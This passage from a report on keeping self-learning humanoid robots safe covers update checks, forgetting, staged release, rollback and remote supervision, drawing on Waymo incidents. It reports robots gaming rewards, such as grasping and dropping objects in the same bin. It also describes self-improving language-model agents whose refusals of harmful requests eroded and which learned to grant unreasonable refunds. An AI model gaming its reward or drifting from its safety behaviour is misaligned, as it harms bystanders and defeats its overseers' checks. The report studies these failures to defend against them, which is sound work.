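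The training data should record each takeover as a failure. If it records only that the box arrived safely, the policy learns that the risky movement worked, much as it does when a filter is used without a penalty. The maker should also be careful about rewarding robots for needing less help. Gao and colleagues warn that withholding necessary assistance can undermine safety, and an operator under pressure to report fewer takeovers may hesitate to take over.

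### When practice teaches the wrong thing

A policy can earn its reward in a way its designers didn't want. In the DayDreamer experiments, an arm got 1 point for grasping an object, lost 1 for dropping it back into the same bin and got 10 for putting it in the other bin. Two standard learning algorithms, tried for comparison, learned only to grasp objects and immediately drop them in the same bin. The points for that cycle add up to zero, but such algorithms give earlier rewards slightly more weight, so the weighted total can still be positive. Wu and colleagues think the algorithms needed more experience than the team could collect.

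ToddlerBot's reliance on the high arm and the warehouse robot's habit of swinging boxes over the aisle to save a second are similar failures. The training score goes up in each case. To catch this, engineers need a measurement that isn't part of the reward, such as how close each box comes to the aisle or how much weight the ropes carry. If the score improves while that measurement gets worse, they should stop the practice and change the reward.

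Learning algorithms can also overestimate actions they have never tried. This often happens with networks that predict how much reward each action will bring, like the one ResFiT trains. Choosing the action with the highest prediction makes the problem worse. Suppose 100 untried actions are all worthless and the predictions for them are usually off by about 1 point in either direction. The highest prediction will typically be about 2.5 points too high, and the robot will choose that action.

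Ankile and colleagues reduce the problem by training several prediction networks and learning from the lowest estimate in a random subset of them. They also draw half of each training batch from human demonstrations. These measures make practice more stable, but they don't limit the harm a robot can do. A growing gap between the predicted reward and the reward the robot actually gets is a useful warning sign. This gap can appear within a few trials when the lighting changes or the boxes come from a new supplier. When it does, the robot should return to its last approved policy until someone has investigated.

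## Checking what a robot has learned before it is used

A robot can return to its last approved policy only if someone has approved one, and a robot that keeps learning keeps producing new policies to assess. Makers of ordinary machines usually had to decide on approval only once per product. Sjoerd van der Zwaan, of the software-testing company Solid Sands, describes how manufacturers used to certify a product, freeze the software tools used to build it and avoid changes wherever possible.

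Approval of one learned version is little evidence that the next is safe, because retraining doesn't show testers which behaviours have changed. When a programmer edits the line that sets the walking speed, testers know where to look. But training can slightly change every weight in the network, so an update that improves a warehouse robot's grip on damp cardboard may also change how it steps backwards. An overall score can miss such changes, since the robot may complete as many tasks as before but take longer to stop.

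### A sequence of checks

Nguyen and colleagues propose that every update pass a series of checks, starting with those that need the fewest resources, before the robot adopts it. People would keep control of the whole process and could still intervene after the update is adopted.

| Check | Requirement | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of change | The update stays close to the approved version | Some robots learn under such limits |
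| Simulated test | The new version behaves safely in a simulator or learned world model | Common in research, seldom a formal condition of release |
| Protected skills | No listed safety skill has got worse | Proposal; the survey's authors know of no humanoid that enforces it |
| Goal | What the robot now pursues still matches what the operator wants | Parts exist, but not as a check on updates |
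| Human control | People can pause learning, restore an earlier version and lock critical parts | Ordinary practice for software, with no agreed form for learning humanoids |

Limiting the size of each update makes a bad one easier to notice and reverse, but the limit has to apply to behaviour, since a small change in the weights can produce a large change in movement. The maker can feed the old and new versions the same recorded situations and compare their commands. It should also measure the change from the last version that people examined, because small changes add up. If each night's update can move the path of a box by up to 2 cm, the path can end up 60 cm further into the aisle after a month.

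Nguyen and colleagues propose tightening the limit whenever the robot is unsure of the outcome. For example, a robot with a new gripper could make only small corrections to its grasp until it had gained experience with that gripper.

A robot's goal is easiest to check when it is written as code. The survey describes Eureka, in which a language model writes the reward functions that robots train on. In simulation, its rewards worked better than those of human experts on 83% of tasks. People can compare two versions of a reward line by line, but they can easily miss what has been left out. For example, a reward for seconds saved per box can look harmless to a reader who doesn't notice that it has no term for the aisle.

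### What the checks catch, and what they cost

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar sequence in simulated handling tasks. The robot received new versions of its skills over six rounds, some with planted faults. A robot that adopted every version completed 72.9% of its tasks by the end, but its rate of unsafe activations had reached 60%. With the checks, it completed 67.4% and had no unsafe activations.

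The first screening stopped 18 of 24 faulty versions and accepted all 18 good ones. The faults it missed were too small to cross its thresholds. The team also used shadow runs, in which the new version computes commands while the old one still moves the robot. These runs found 40% of the faults caught before activation. However, a shadow run can't show what would have happened if the robot had followed the new version's commands, for example by stepping left where the old version stepped right.

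Checks also block updates that may be fine. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compared each candidate version of a skill with the current one over 30 simulated attempts and rejected it if its average score was more than 10% lower. This rejected all 12 versions that the team had deliberately damaged, but the damage was so severe that this result was nearly certain. It also rejected 22.5% of the other versions, ranging from none in two of the four runs to half in another. Some of those rejections may have been correct, since ordinary training can also make a skill worse.

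Allowing a 10% drop in score is risky if each version is compared only with its predecessor. Seven updates that each used the full allowance would all pass the check but leave the robot with 48% of its original score. Each new version should therefore also be compared with the original approved version.

The same experiments included a safety shield that blocked dangerous actions. It cut violations by 98% to 100% on five of six tasks, but the robot completed none of the tasks because the shield mostly stopped it from moving. The result looked excellent at first because the team had scored the shield only on violations. A release test needs to record whether the robot can still complete its tasks.

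The program that scores the updates can also overrate them. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) simulates software agents that choose their own updates. When the scoring program was sufficiently over-optimistic, adopting every apparent improvement did harm in 2,997 of 3,000 series of updates. A strict statistical check prevented harm in all 3,000, but its statistical power was only 66% with the smallest samples, so it rejected many useful updates.

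### Skills the robot must not lose

When a neural network learns something new, training can overwrite the weights that an older skill depended on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Safety skills are especially vulnerable because robots seldom use them. The warehouse robot moves 400 boxes a night but may go for months without having to recover from a stumble while someone is beside it, so its recent experience contains almost nothing that would reinforce that skill.

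Researchers can reduce forgetting on robot arms. Nguyen and colleagues report that one system, LEGION, learned ten handling tasks with an average forgetting score of zero and 84% success. SkillsCrafter, which learned 18 skills, still had 16% forgetting, compared with 20.8% for the best alternative. These scores are averages over all skills:

$$\varphi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(a_k^{\text{best}} - a_k^{\text{now}}\right),$$

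where $K$ is the number of skills and $a_k$ is how well the robot performs skill $k$. If a robot has 50 skills and completely loses one, $\varphi$ is only 0.02. That would be a good result unless the lost skill was kneeling before the power goes off.

The protected-skill check therefore has to test each safety skill separately, which takes many trials. Suppose a controlled stop fails 1% of the time, and the maker wants to detect an update that raises this to 3%. The maker runs 300 stops and refuses the update if six or more fail. This rule lets through about 11% of updates that triple the failure rate and refuses about 8% of those that leave it unchanged. If the maker applies the same rule to 20 protected skills, a harmless update would pass every test only 18% of the time. The maker can fix this by running thousands of trials per skill, but in practice that means running them in simulation.

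Some forgetting is useful. After its knee is repaired, for example, the robot should discard what it had learned about the worn joint. Protecting results, such as stopping from 1.5 m/s within half a second, therefore makes more sense than protecting the movements that used to achieve them.

### Software agents that became less safe

The best evidence that self-improvement can erode safety comes from software. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied language-model agents that changed themselves by retraining, storing memories, making tools or rearranging their workflow. The researchers call the unintended harm that can result "misevolution".

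One coding agent initially refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. After it worked through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and stored the lessons in its memory, it refused 54.4%, although its weights had not changed. Another agent's refusal rate dropped from 36.3% to 5.6% after it adjusted its workflow to do better on harmless coding tasks. The new workflow produced three answers and chose among them, and the researchers found that this step could favour a more detailed answer even when the detail made it more harmful.

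Across eight models, agents created a vulnerable tool or used a sound one unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. When given outside software containing hidden malicious code, even the best model rejected only 7.3% of it.

Retraining eroded safety gradually, but memories could erode it suddenly. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily until about the 60th round of conversations. Shortly before that, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. Telling agents to treat memories as references rather than rules helped only partly. The coding agent's refusal rate, which had fallen to 54.4%, rose to 66.9%, still far below its original level.

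These models are from 2024 and 2025 and the tests involved text and code, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a walking robot would behave. The mechanism is more likely to apply to robots. Each agent improved at something harmless while nothing in the process measured safety, and the warehouse robot learned to swing boxes over the aisle in the same way. The refund case suggests that a robot could learn an unsafe habit from one rewarded shift. A maker who tests only new weights would miss a habit stored in the robot's memory.

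### When the robot's model of its body is out of date

The misevolution study did not cover physical wear, which doesn't affect software. Nguyen and colleagues argue that robots have a fifth route to failure, which they call body drift. A robot's joints loosen, its sensors shift and technicians replace its hands, but its software may keep using an old description of its body.

The same description often goes into the simulator that tests updates. Suppose the robot could brake at 2 m/s² when new, but wear has reduced this to 1.6 m/s². An updated policy walks towards a rack at 1.5 m/s and starts braking 60 cm away. In the simulator, which still assumes 2 m/s², the robot stops after 56 cm and passes the test. The real robot would need 70 cm, so it would hit the rack at almost 0.6 m/s. More simulated runs would not reveal the problem, because they would all use the same wrong braking figure.

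Nguyen and colleagues' survey finds that existing safeguards largely overlook the need to check what a robot has learned before it is used. Some of the necessary techniques exist. For example, one legged robot learned a model of its own movement from an onboard camera and could detect damage by comparing the model's predictions with the camera's images. The survey also describes a monitor for unfamiliar conditions that improved detection over the best alternative by 37% in simulation, but by only 12.5% on real hardware.

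A simple routine before each shift would catch many cases where the robot no longer matches its simulator. With nobody nearby, the robot could squat, lift a known weight and brake from a slow walk, then compare the results with the simulator's predictions. If they differ too much, the maker should correct the simulator before testing any more updates, and repeat the safety tests for the version already in use. This check is needed even when the robot scores well at its work, because a learning robot may compensate for a weak knee by leaning on the other one until the weak knee fails.

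### The hours that each version needs

A new version has no record of working near people, even if it passes every check. The $3/n$ limit for injuries also applies to dangerous failures. If the robots are updated weekly, data from a fleet of 1,000 can show only that each version fails dangerously less than about 2 times in 100,000 hours. Showing a rate below one per million hours would take 150 days without an update.

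These figures assume no dangerous failures. If one occurs, the limit becomes about $4.7/n$ and the fleet needs 237 days. Fixing the fault creates a new version, so the count starts again.

For driverless cars, *Certified Control* (2021) cites an estimate that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it kills fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Tests before release are far smaller. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes policies trained on data from 96 working robots. The team tested them 120 times per task on two robots that had contributed no data. This is a careful test of ability, but even if all 120 attempts succeeded, they would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 2.5%.

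*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) points out that only large-scale use can settle how safe a self-driving car is, but the remaining uncertainty is a reason not to allow large-scale use. Makers have several partial solutions to this problem.

### Counting earlier evidence

Safe operation before a small update may still count as evidence after it, but it can count for much less. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated how far a car's safe driving in winter supports a claim about its safety in summer in the same city. In their example, an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure supported the claim about as much as 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios already complete, adding the 1,000 winter ones raised confidence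 in the claim from 84.4% to 89.9%, and further winter driving would have added little.

This method is cautious but may still not suit robots that keep learning. In the example, only the season changed and the car's software stayed the same. The team leaves software updates to future work. An assessor can check weather records to judge whether summer is easier, but has no comparable basis for being 90% sure that a retrained policy is no worse than the old one.

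### Safety layers that learning can't change

A fixed safety layer is a better answer for dangers that can be written as simple limits. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) notes that a subsystem with a simple job, such as bringing the vehicle to a safe stop, can avoid machine learning altogether, so engineers can verify it by conventional means. The rate of dangerous failures is then

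$$\text{rate} = d \times q,$$

where $d$ is how often the policy proposes something dangerous and $q$ is the chance that the layer fails to stop it.

If the policy makes a dangerous proposal once every 100 hours ($d$) and the layer misses one in 10,000 of them ($q$), one gets through every million hours on average. The maker can measure $d$ quickly, since a fleet of 1,000 robots would log about 1,400 such proposals in a week. Evidence about $q$ can build up even if the policy is updated weekly, because the layer stays the same. The fleet would need about 21 weeks without a miss to show that $q$ is below 1 in 10,000.

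The weakness is that $q$ depends on what the policy proposes. A new policy may swing boxes round the end of a rack, where the sensors detect people late, and the layer will then miss more of its dangerous movements than the old record suggests. An update can also raise $d$. If dangerous proposals come every 10 hours instead of every 100, the combined rate rises tenfold even though the layer works as well as before. A layer that limits force and distance also won't stop the robot from leaving a box in front of a fire door.

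Some safety layers are only partly independent of the policy. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026) describes a system that decides whether a humanoid doing side flips should carry on, abandon the movement or fall protectively. The system protected the robot's head whichever of 16 versions of a policy was controlling it. The versions were saved at different points in training, and some were barely trained. The controllers for aborting and falling stayed the same for all 16, but the network that predicts whether the policy will succeed needs retraining for every new policy.

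### Releasing to a few robots first

A maker can also limit the damage from a faulty update by installing it on a few robots first. If the fault causes a dangerous failure every 10,000 operating hours on average, installing the update on all 1,000 robots at once would lead to about 14 expected failures in the first week, compared with 0.14 if only ten robots receive it.

But the small trial will probably miss the fault, because there is an 87% chance that ten robots will run for a week without such a failure. If 100 robots then try the update for another week, there is still about a one in five chance that neither stage produces a failure and the fault reaches the whole fleet. If near misses are ten times as common as failures, recording them would almost certainly reveal the fault during these two stages.

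The maker should fix the pass criteria before the trial starts, so that nobody can relax them to suit the results. A problem that affects only a few robots may barely change the fleet average. If 20 robots in a fleet of 1,000 have an older gripper and an update raises the share of boxes they drop from 1% to 5%, the fleet average rises only from 1% to 1.08%. The trial group therefore needs to include every combination of hardware and software in use, and the maker should report the results for each combination separately.

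*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a more formal version of staged release. Each stage depends on a cautious estimate of the chance that the vehicles will get through a set future period without a failure. Staging still takes time, which conflicts with weekly updates, and it uses the first people to meet the robots as test subjects. The first stage should be in locked aisles, although that provides little evidence about how the robot behaves around people.

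### Going back to an earlier version

Staged release depends on being able to undo an update, which does not always work. In the simulated trials of staged checks, rollback restored safe operation in about 80% of cases when conditions had changed after activation. In the experiments with damaged skills, an automatic rollback was set to trigger when performance fell by more than 15%. It caught nine of 12 damaged versions. The three it missed were all in the same run, where the measured drops were between 6% and 13.4%.

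To be able to return a robot to an earlier policy, the maker has to keep the exact files it approved, because rebuilding them may not produce identical copies. *The Artifact Promotion Control Model* (2026) cites a study that rebuilt 1,096 packaged software images from their original instructions, and only four came out identical. The robot's memory needs restoring too, or the old policy will start with the memory left by the new version. The robot should also put down anything it is carrying and stand still before switching, since changing policy while it is walking could make it fall.

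An old policy may no longer suit the robot. If the robot's hand or the floor has changed since the policy was approved, the maker should repeat the safety tests before relying on it. Rolling back to an old policy also can't undo an injury. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) notes that "Physical systems are not Git repositories". Git is a tool that programmers use to restore earlier code.

### A written argument for each release

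In a safety case, the maker sets out in writing why a machine is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, follows this approach. A safety case suits learning robots better than a fixed list of tests because the maker can see which claims an update affects. Under the template in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), the maker revises and reissues the case after every design change. The maker also assesses the risk of not updating, which can be greater than the risk of updating if the current version has a serious flaw.

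*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) adds that the argument should cover future releases, and describes safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim still holds. For the warehouse robot, one claim might be that no box crosses the edge of the aisle while a person is within 3 m, and the indicator would be the number of times a box does so each night. It would have recorded the swinging habit as a violation on the first night someone walked past, provided the sensors detected the person.

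A safety case can be persuasive but wrong. The people who write it usually work for the company that wants to release the update, and they may overlook a hazard. Revising and reviewing it also takes time, and a team can't seriously reconsider it every night. Nightly learning is therefore compatible with a safety case only if the case sets limits in advance and software blocks any update outside them.

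### Measuring a robot that keeps changing

A test of one version doesn't show whether the robot is getting safer or more dangerous over time. Nguyen and colleagues propose four measures to track this. The adaptation rate is how quickly the robot recovers after a change. The forgetting rate is the $\varphi$ given earlier. The transient cost is the work lost during recovery. The safety-regression rate is the share of update steps at which the robot doesn't meet its safety requirements.

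Suppose the warehouse lays a new floor, and the robot's nightly total falls from 400 boxes to 300, then climbs to 340, 370 and 390. If recovery means returning to within 5% of the old total, the robot recovers three updates after the drop. Its adaptation rate is 1/3 and its transient cost is 200 boxes. If it failed to meet its safety requirements after 2 of its last 50 updates, its safety-regression rate is 4%.

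These measures conflict, because a robot that changes quickly tends to forget more. The safety measure counts a slightly late stop and a blow to someone's head equally, so the maker should list serious violations separately. A robot can also improve its scores by avoiding difficult jobs, which is a reason for people, rather than the robot, to choose the tests. No benchmark yet measures humanoids this way, and Nguyen and colleagues consider that the most important gap in the field.

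They also note that there is no agreed way to audit a learned change afterwards. A useful release record for the warehouse robot would include at least the following:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Stored files and checksums for the weights, memory, workflow and safety layer |
| Body | Hands, motors and sensors fitted, and the result of the latest body check |
| Origin | The shifts that supplied the data, the reward, and every time a person took over |
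| Difference | The largest changes in movement since the last version that people examined |
| Tests | Attempts and failures for each protected skill, and the simulator version |
| Release | The robots in each stage and the results that would halt it |
| Return | The version to restore, the date of the last practice rollback, and effects that nobody can reverse |
| Approval | Who allowed the release, and which claims in the safety case they reviewed |

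The entry on differences would have been the most useful for catching the swinging habit. The robot dropped no more boxes than before and finished sooner, so its test scores would have looked fine, but the record would have shown its boxes passing through the aisle.

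## Supervising robots from a distance

When a company calls its robots unsupervised, it usually means that nobody is standing next to them. One remote supervisor normally looks after several robots, and European law requires autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function. The warehouse robot's supervisor might sit at a desk in another city and cover ten or more aisles. A remote supervisor can catch some of the faults that pre-release checks missed, but is too slow to prevent most collisions.

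### Watching, advising, driving and stopping

A supervisor can watch robots for signs of trouble, answer a robot's request for guidance, steer a robot by remote control, or order it to stop. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) assigns managing a fleet and helping a single vehicle to different roles. It cites an argument that one person can't do both at once, because understanding the situation around even one vehicle takes too much attention.

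Suppose a supervisor needs 5 s to notice a problem, understand it and press a stop button. At 1.5 m/s, the warehouse robot walks 7.5 m in that time, whereas its own safety system can halt it within about half a metre. If a cleaner is walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the two will meet before the supervisor presses the button unless they start at least 15.5 m apart. The network adds more delay. *Advice, not control* (2026), by the driverless-taxi company Waymo, gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. With a delay of 250 milliseconds in each direction, the robot would walk another 75 cm.

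| Job | Rough response time | Useful for | Too slow for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | Seconds to minutes, if the person is looking | A box left by a fire door | Any sudden movement |
| Advising | Seconds to minutes, including the wait | A robot that has paused because it is unsure | Dangers that arise while the robot moves |
| Driving remotely | Tenths of a second, once connected | Moving a stuck robot slowly out of the way | Keeping a humanoid balanced |
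| Stopping | About 5 s | Ending a dangerous habit | The first blow |

A remote stop is still useful. The warehouse robot swings a box over the aisle about once every 90 s, so a supervisor who sees one swing has plenty of time to stop the robot before the next.

Remote driving depends most on the network. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven American driverless-vehicle companies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The report found average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Tesla lets its staff drive cars remotely at up to 10 mph. A remote supervisor could similarly choose where a humanoid robot walks, but the robot has to balance itself.

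Other companies mostly limit staff to giving advice. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that its trucks act on a suggestion only if they can do so safely. If nobody answers a request, the truck must stay safe on its own, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo wrote in a letter published with Aurora's that answers arrive in "a matter of seconds" on average and that requests for help aren't designed to avoid collisions.

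A crash in Santa Monica, California, shows this division of work. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that a student stepped between queuing cars into the path of a Waymo travelling at 17 mph. The car braked by itself but still hit the student, who reported minor injuries. A remote assistant then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

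### How many robots one person can look after

Suppose each robot asks for help every 30 minutes on average, and each request takes the supervisor 2 minutes. Ten robots then send one request every 3 minutes, which keeps the supervisor busy two-thirds of the time. Robots also have to wait, because requests arrive at random and sometimes bunch together. If $\lambda$ requests arrive per minute and the supervisor can handle $\mu$ per minute, a simple queue gives an average wait of

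$$W = \frac{\lambda}{\mu(\mu - \lambda)}.$$

With $\lambda = 1/3$ and $\mu = 1/2$, the average wait is 4 minutes, and about one request in eight waits more than 10 minutes. With fifteen robots, requests arrive as fast as the supervisor can handle them, so the queue grows without limit.

That formula assumes that requests arrive at the same rate however many robots are already waiting. The last column of the table assumes instead that a waiting robot makes no further requests. This limits the queue, but only because more of the robots are standing idle.

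| Robots | Share of supervisor's time needed | Average wait, simple queue | Average wait, if waiting robots ask nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 1 minute | 0.6 minutes |
| 10 | 67% | 4 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 8 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| 14 | 93% | 28 minutes | 3.9 minutes |
| 15 | 100% | no limit | 4.6 minutes |

On either assumption, the robot must be safe alone for minutes at a time. It should put down its box, move clear of doors and enter its minimum-risk condition before it asks for help or while it waits.

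Staffing ratios vary widely in practice. In *HELP* (2026), a method for training robots, two people supervise twelve robots. One steers robots remotely, while the other stays on the floor to reset scenes and decide which robots need to be taken over. Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. Its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, so the staff can give each mile at most about 11 seconds of attention on average. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their remote staff intervene, so outsiders cannot calculate how busy the staff are.

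Requests for help can also peak dangerously even when their average rate is low. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked staff for confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Wang's *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, some of which blocked fire engines and buses.

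KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo, and that the company's staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Some stalled cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, notes that staff who treat each car separately may struggle to clear such a jam.

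Waymo responded partly by giving its cars more information about power cuts, so they would need to ask for help less often. A warehouse should likewise prepare its robots for foreseeable events. If the lights fail and ten robots request help at once, the last will wait 18 minutes for a single supervisor. With a standing instruction to put down the box and kneel clear of the exits, the robots could act without waiting for an answer. The supervisor's log should record the longest waits as well as the average, because the longest waits show an overload sooner.

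### How a robot can know that it needs help

A remote supervisor may not notice a problem for hours, so the robot has to recognise its own difficulties. One method is to measure distribution shift, which is how much the current camera images differ from those the policy was trained on. Another is to use the policy to generate several possible next movements for the same situation. If they differ widely, the policy is probably uncertain.

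Unfamiliar images and uncertainty about the next movement can both mislead as signs that a robot is about to fail. A new colour of tape may make a carton look unfamiliar without affecting the job, and a policy that is consistently wrong may show little uncertainty. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes FIPER, a monitor that raises an alarm only when both signs appear. It predicted 91% of failures. Raising an alarm when either sign appears catches more failures, and earlier, but causes many more false alarms. The paper suggests that this may be the better setting where a failure could endanger people.

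A robot may also fail without behaving erratically, for example by trying the same grasp for ten minutes. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which monitors a policy's planned movements for abrupt changes and uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing. Sentinel detects failures as they happen rather than predicting them, so it suits a stuck robot better than one about to drop a box. It has no formal guarantee of detecting a failure.

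Even a low rate of false alarms can make robots wait much longer for help. Suppose the warehouse robot would mishandle four of its 400 boxes a night. A monitor that catches 91% of these failures, and wrongly flags an assumed 5% of the other boxes, makes about 23 requests a night. Five in six of them are unnecessary, and the monitor still misses about one failure every three nights. If ten such robots share a supervisor who spends 2 minutes on each request, the average wait is about 7 minutes. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 1% would cut that to about 40 seconds.

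That reduction usually means missing more failures, as it did with Sun and colleagues' monitor for humanoid stops.

Engineers can at least choose the false-alarm rate. In conformal prediction, they record the highest uncertainty score in each of, say, 99 successful runs and set the alarm threshold at the 95th lowest of these scores. Under the same conditions, a new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of triggering an alarm. Robots can use the same technique to decide when to ask a question. The warehouse robot could score each place where it might put a box, keep every place that passes a calibrated threshold, and, if more than one remains, ask the supervisor which to use.

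The threshold limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the robot will notice a failure. It also stops being valid when conditions change, including when the policy is updated, so the maker of a robot that keeps learning has to recalibrate the monitor with every update. Failures without an earlier request for help are the clearest sign that the monitor has become unreliable.

A correct warning is useful only if someone or something can still act on it. *RESCUE* (2026) tests this by returning a robot to the state it was in when an alarm sounded and measuring whether an intervention can still save the task. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to gain time by predicting the results of a movement before the robot makes it. But a few seconds' warning doesn't help a supervisor who takes minutes to answer, so the alarm should make the robot pause safely before sending the supervisor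 a request.

### Inattention and misplaced trust

People are poor at watching for rare events. In 1948, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth described experiments in which volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. A supervisor who watches ten quiet aisles all night has a similar task, with even fewer events.

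People can trust a robot too much even when they are alert. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues simulated a fire in which a robot offered to guide people out. All 26 participants followed it, although half of them had seen the same robot navigate badly minutes earlier. The participants were untrained and in a hurry, so trained supervisors might well do better, but the experiment suggests that one visible mistake isn't enough to make people cautious.

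In the best-documented recent case, a remote supervisor gave a self-driving car a wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigator, describes a Waymo in Austin, Texas, that correctly stopped for a school bus on 12 January. The car sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The car then drove past while children were boarding, but hit nobody.

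The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant was wrong. Markey's office points out that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles reject unsafe advice. A robot should act immediately on a supervisor's answer that makes it more cautious. If the answer would make it less cautious, the robot should first check it against its own sensors or ask a second person.

False alarms make such mistakes more likely. In the example with 23 requests a night, a supervisor who always answered "carry on" without looking would be right about five times in six. A company can check whether supervisors are looking by planting test requests for which the right answer is to stop. Answers that come too quickly for anyone to have examined the images are another warning sign.

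Fatigue probably makes this worse. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while Tesla's typically spend 7.5 hours a shift at their screens. Neither company gives error rates that would show whether the longer shifts lead to more errors.

### What driverless taxis show

Driverless taxis are the largest test so far of powerful machines that work among the public with only remote help. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares the cars' crashes per million miles with Waymo's estimate for human drivers.

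| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The estimate for human drivers comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same cities, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that last adjustment, Waymo would still find a reduction of about 74% in injury crashes.

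Waymo did this analysis itself, but it uses crash reports that companies must file with the regulator and publishes the data so that others can repeat the work. An earlier version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), appeared in a journal and covered 56.7 million miles. IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, supports the general conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It warns that human and driverless crash reports need laborious adjustment before anyone can compare them, and that other companies don't publish the mileage needed for the comparison.

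These figures are strong evidence that Waymo's service injures fewer people than ordinary driving does. They cover the whole service, including its remote staff, so they don't measure how safe the cars would be without help. They also leave out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo and some kinds of harm, such as delaying an ambulance.

A fault can also spread through the whole fleet without affecting the crash rate. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, traces one such fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The cars already had a feature that made them move if they were blocking a bus. The release changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, some cars stopped correctly for a school bus but drove on while its lights were still flashing, because the software wrongly classified them as blocking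 the bus.

All 3,067 cars had the fault. Police issued 12 citations related to it, but no collision resulted. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a correction in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first case. A fleet can therefore receive a correction within days once engineers have found the cause, but finding it may take much longer.

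The correction may not have been sufficient. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March 2026. At least one of the later incidents, in Austin, also involved the assistant's wrong answer, so a software update alone might not have prevented it.

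Much of this evidence doesn't carry over to humanoids:

- A car can stop and switch off its motor without falling over.
- Roads have lanes, signals and shared rules, while a warehouse aisle has few of these and a home has almost none.
- A taxi should never touch a person or an obstacle, but a humanoid handles objects all day and may have to work within arm's reach of people.
- Waymo sends the same tested software to its whole fleet, so its record says little about robots that each learn different habits from their own shifts.
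- Police reports supply a human crash rate for comparison, and nobody has an equivalent figure for people carrying boxes past one another.

Staffing problems carry over much better, because wrong answers and sudden peaks in requests occur whether the machine has wheels or legs.

### Securing the link

Any connection that lets a supervisor move a 70 kg robot could let an intruder move it too. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* lists this kind of security among the duties that have no counterpart in the governance of purely digital AI. The risk is greater with a fleet, because someone who gains control of the update server could change every robot at once.

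The most reliable defence is to limit what remote commands can do. Aurora designed its trucks to accept no remote steering, braking or acceleration, so an intruder who gets into the support system can't drive them. Tesla allows remote driving, but only from a standstill, at limited speed and after checks on the connection and the car. No remote command should be able to raise the warehouse robot's force limits, shrink its protective zones or disable its fallback controller.

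The robot also needs to know who sent a command. In letters published with Aurora's, Tesla says its staff must use a physical security device to log in, and May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, says its vehicles and support system verify each other with digital certificates. Each command should also carry a time and a serial number, so that an intruder can't record a genuine "resume" message and send it again when somebody is standing in front of the robot.

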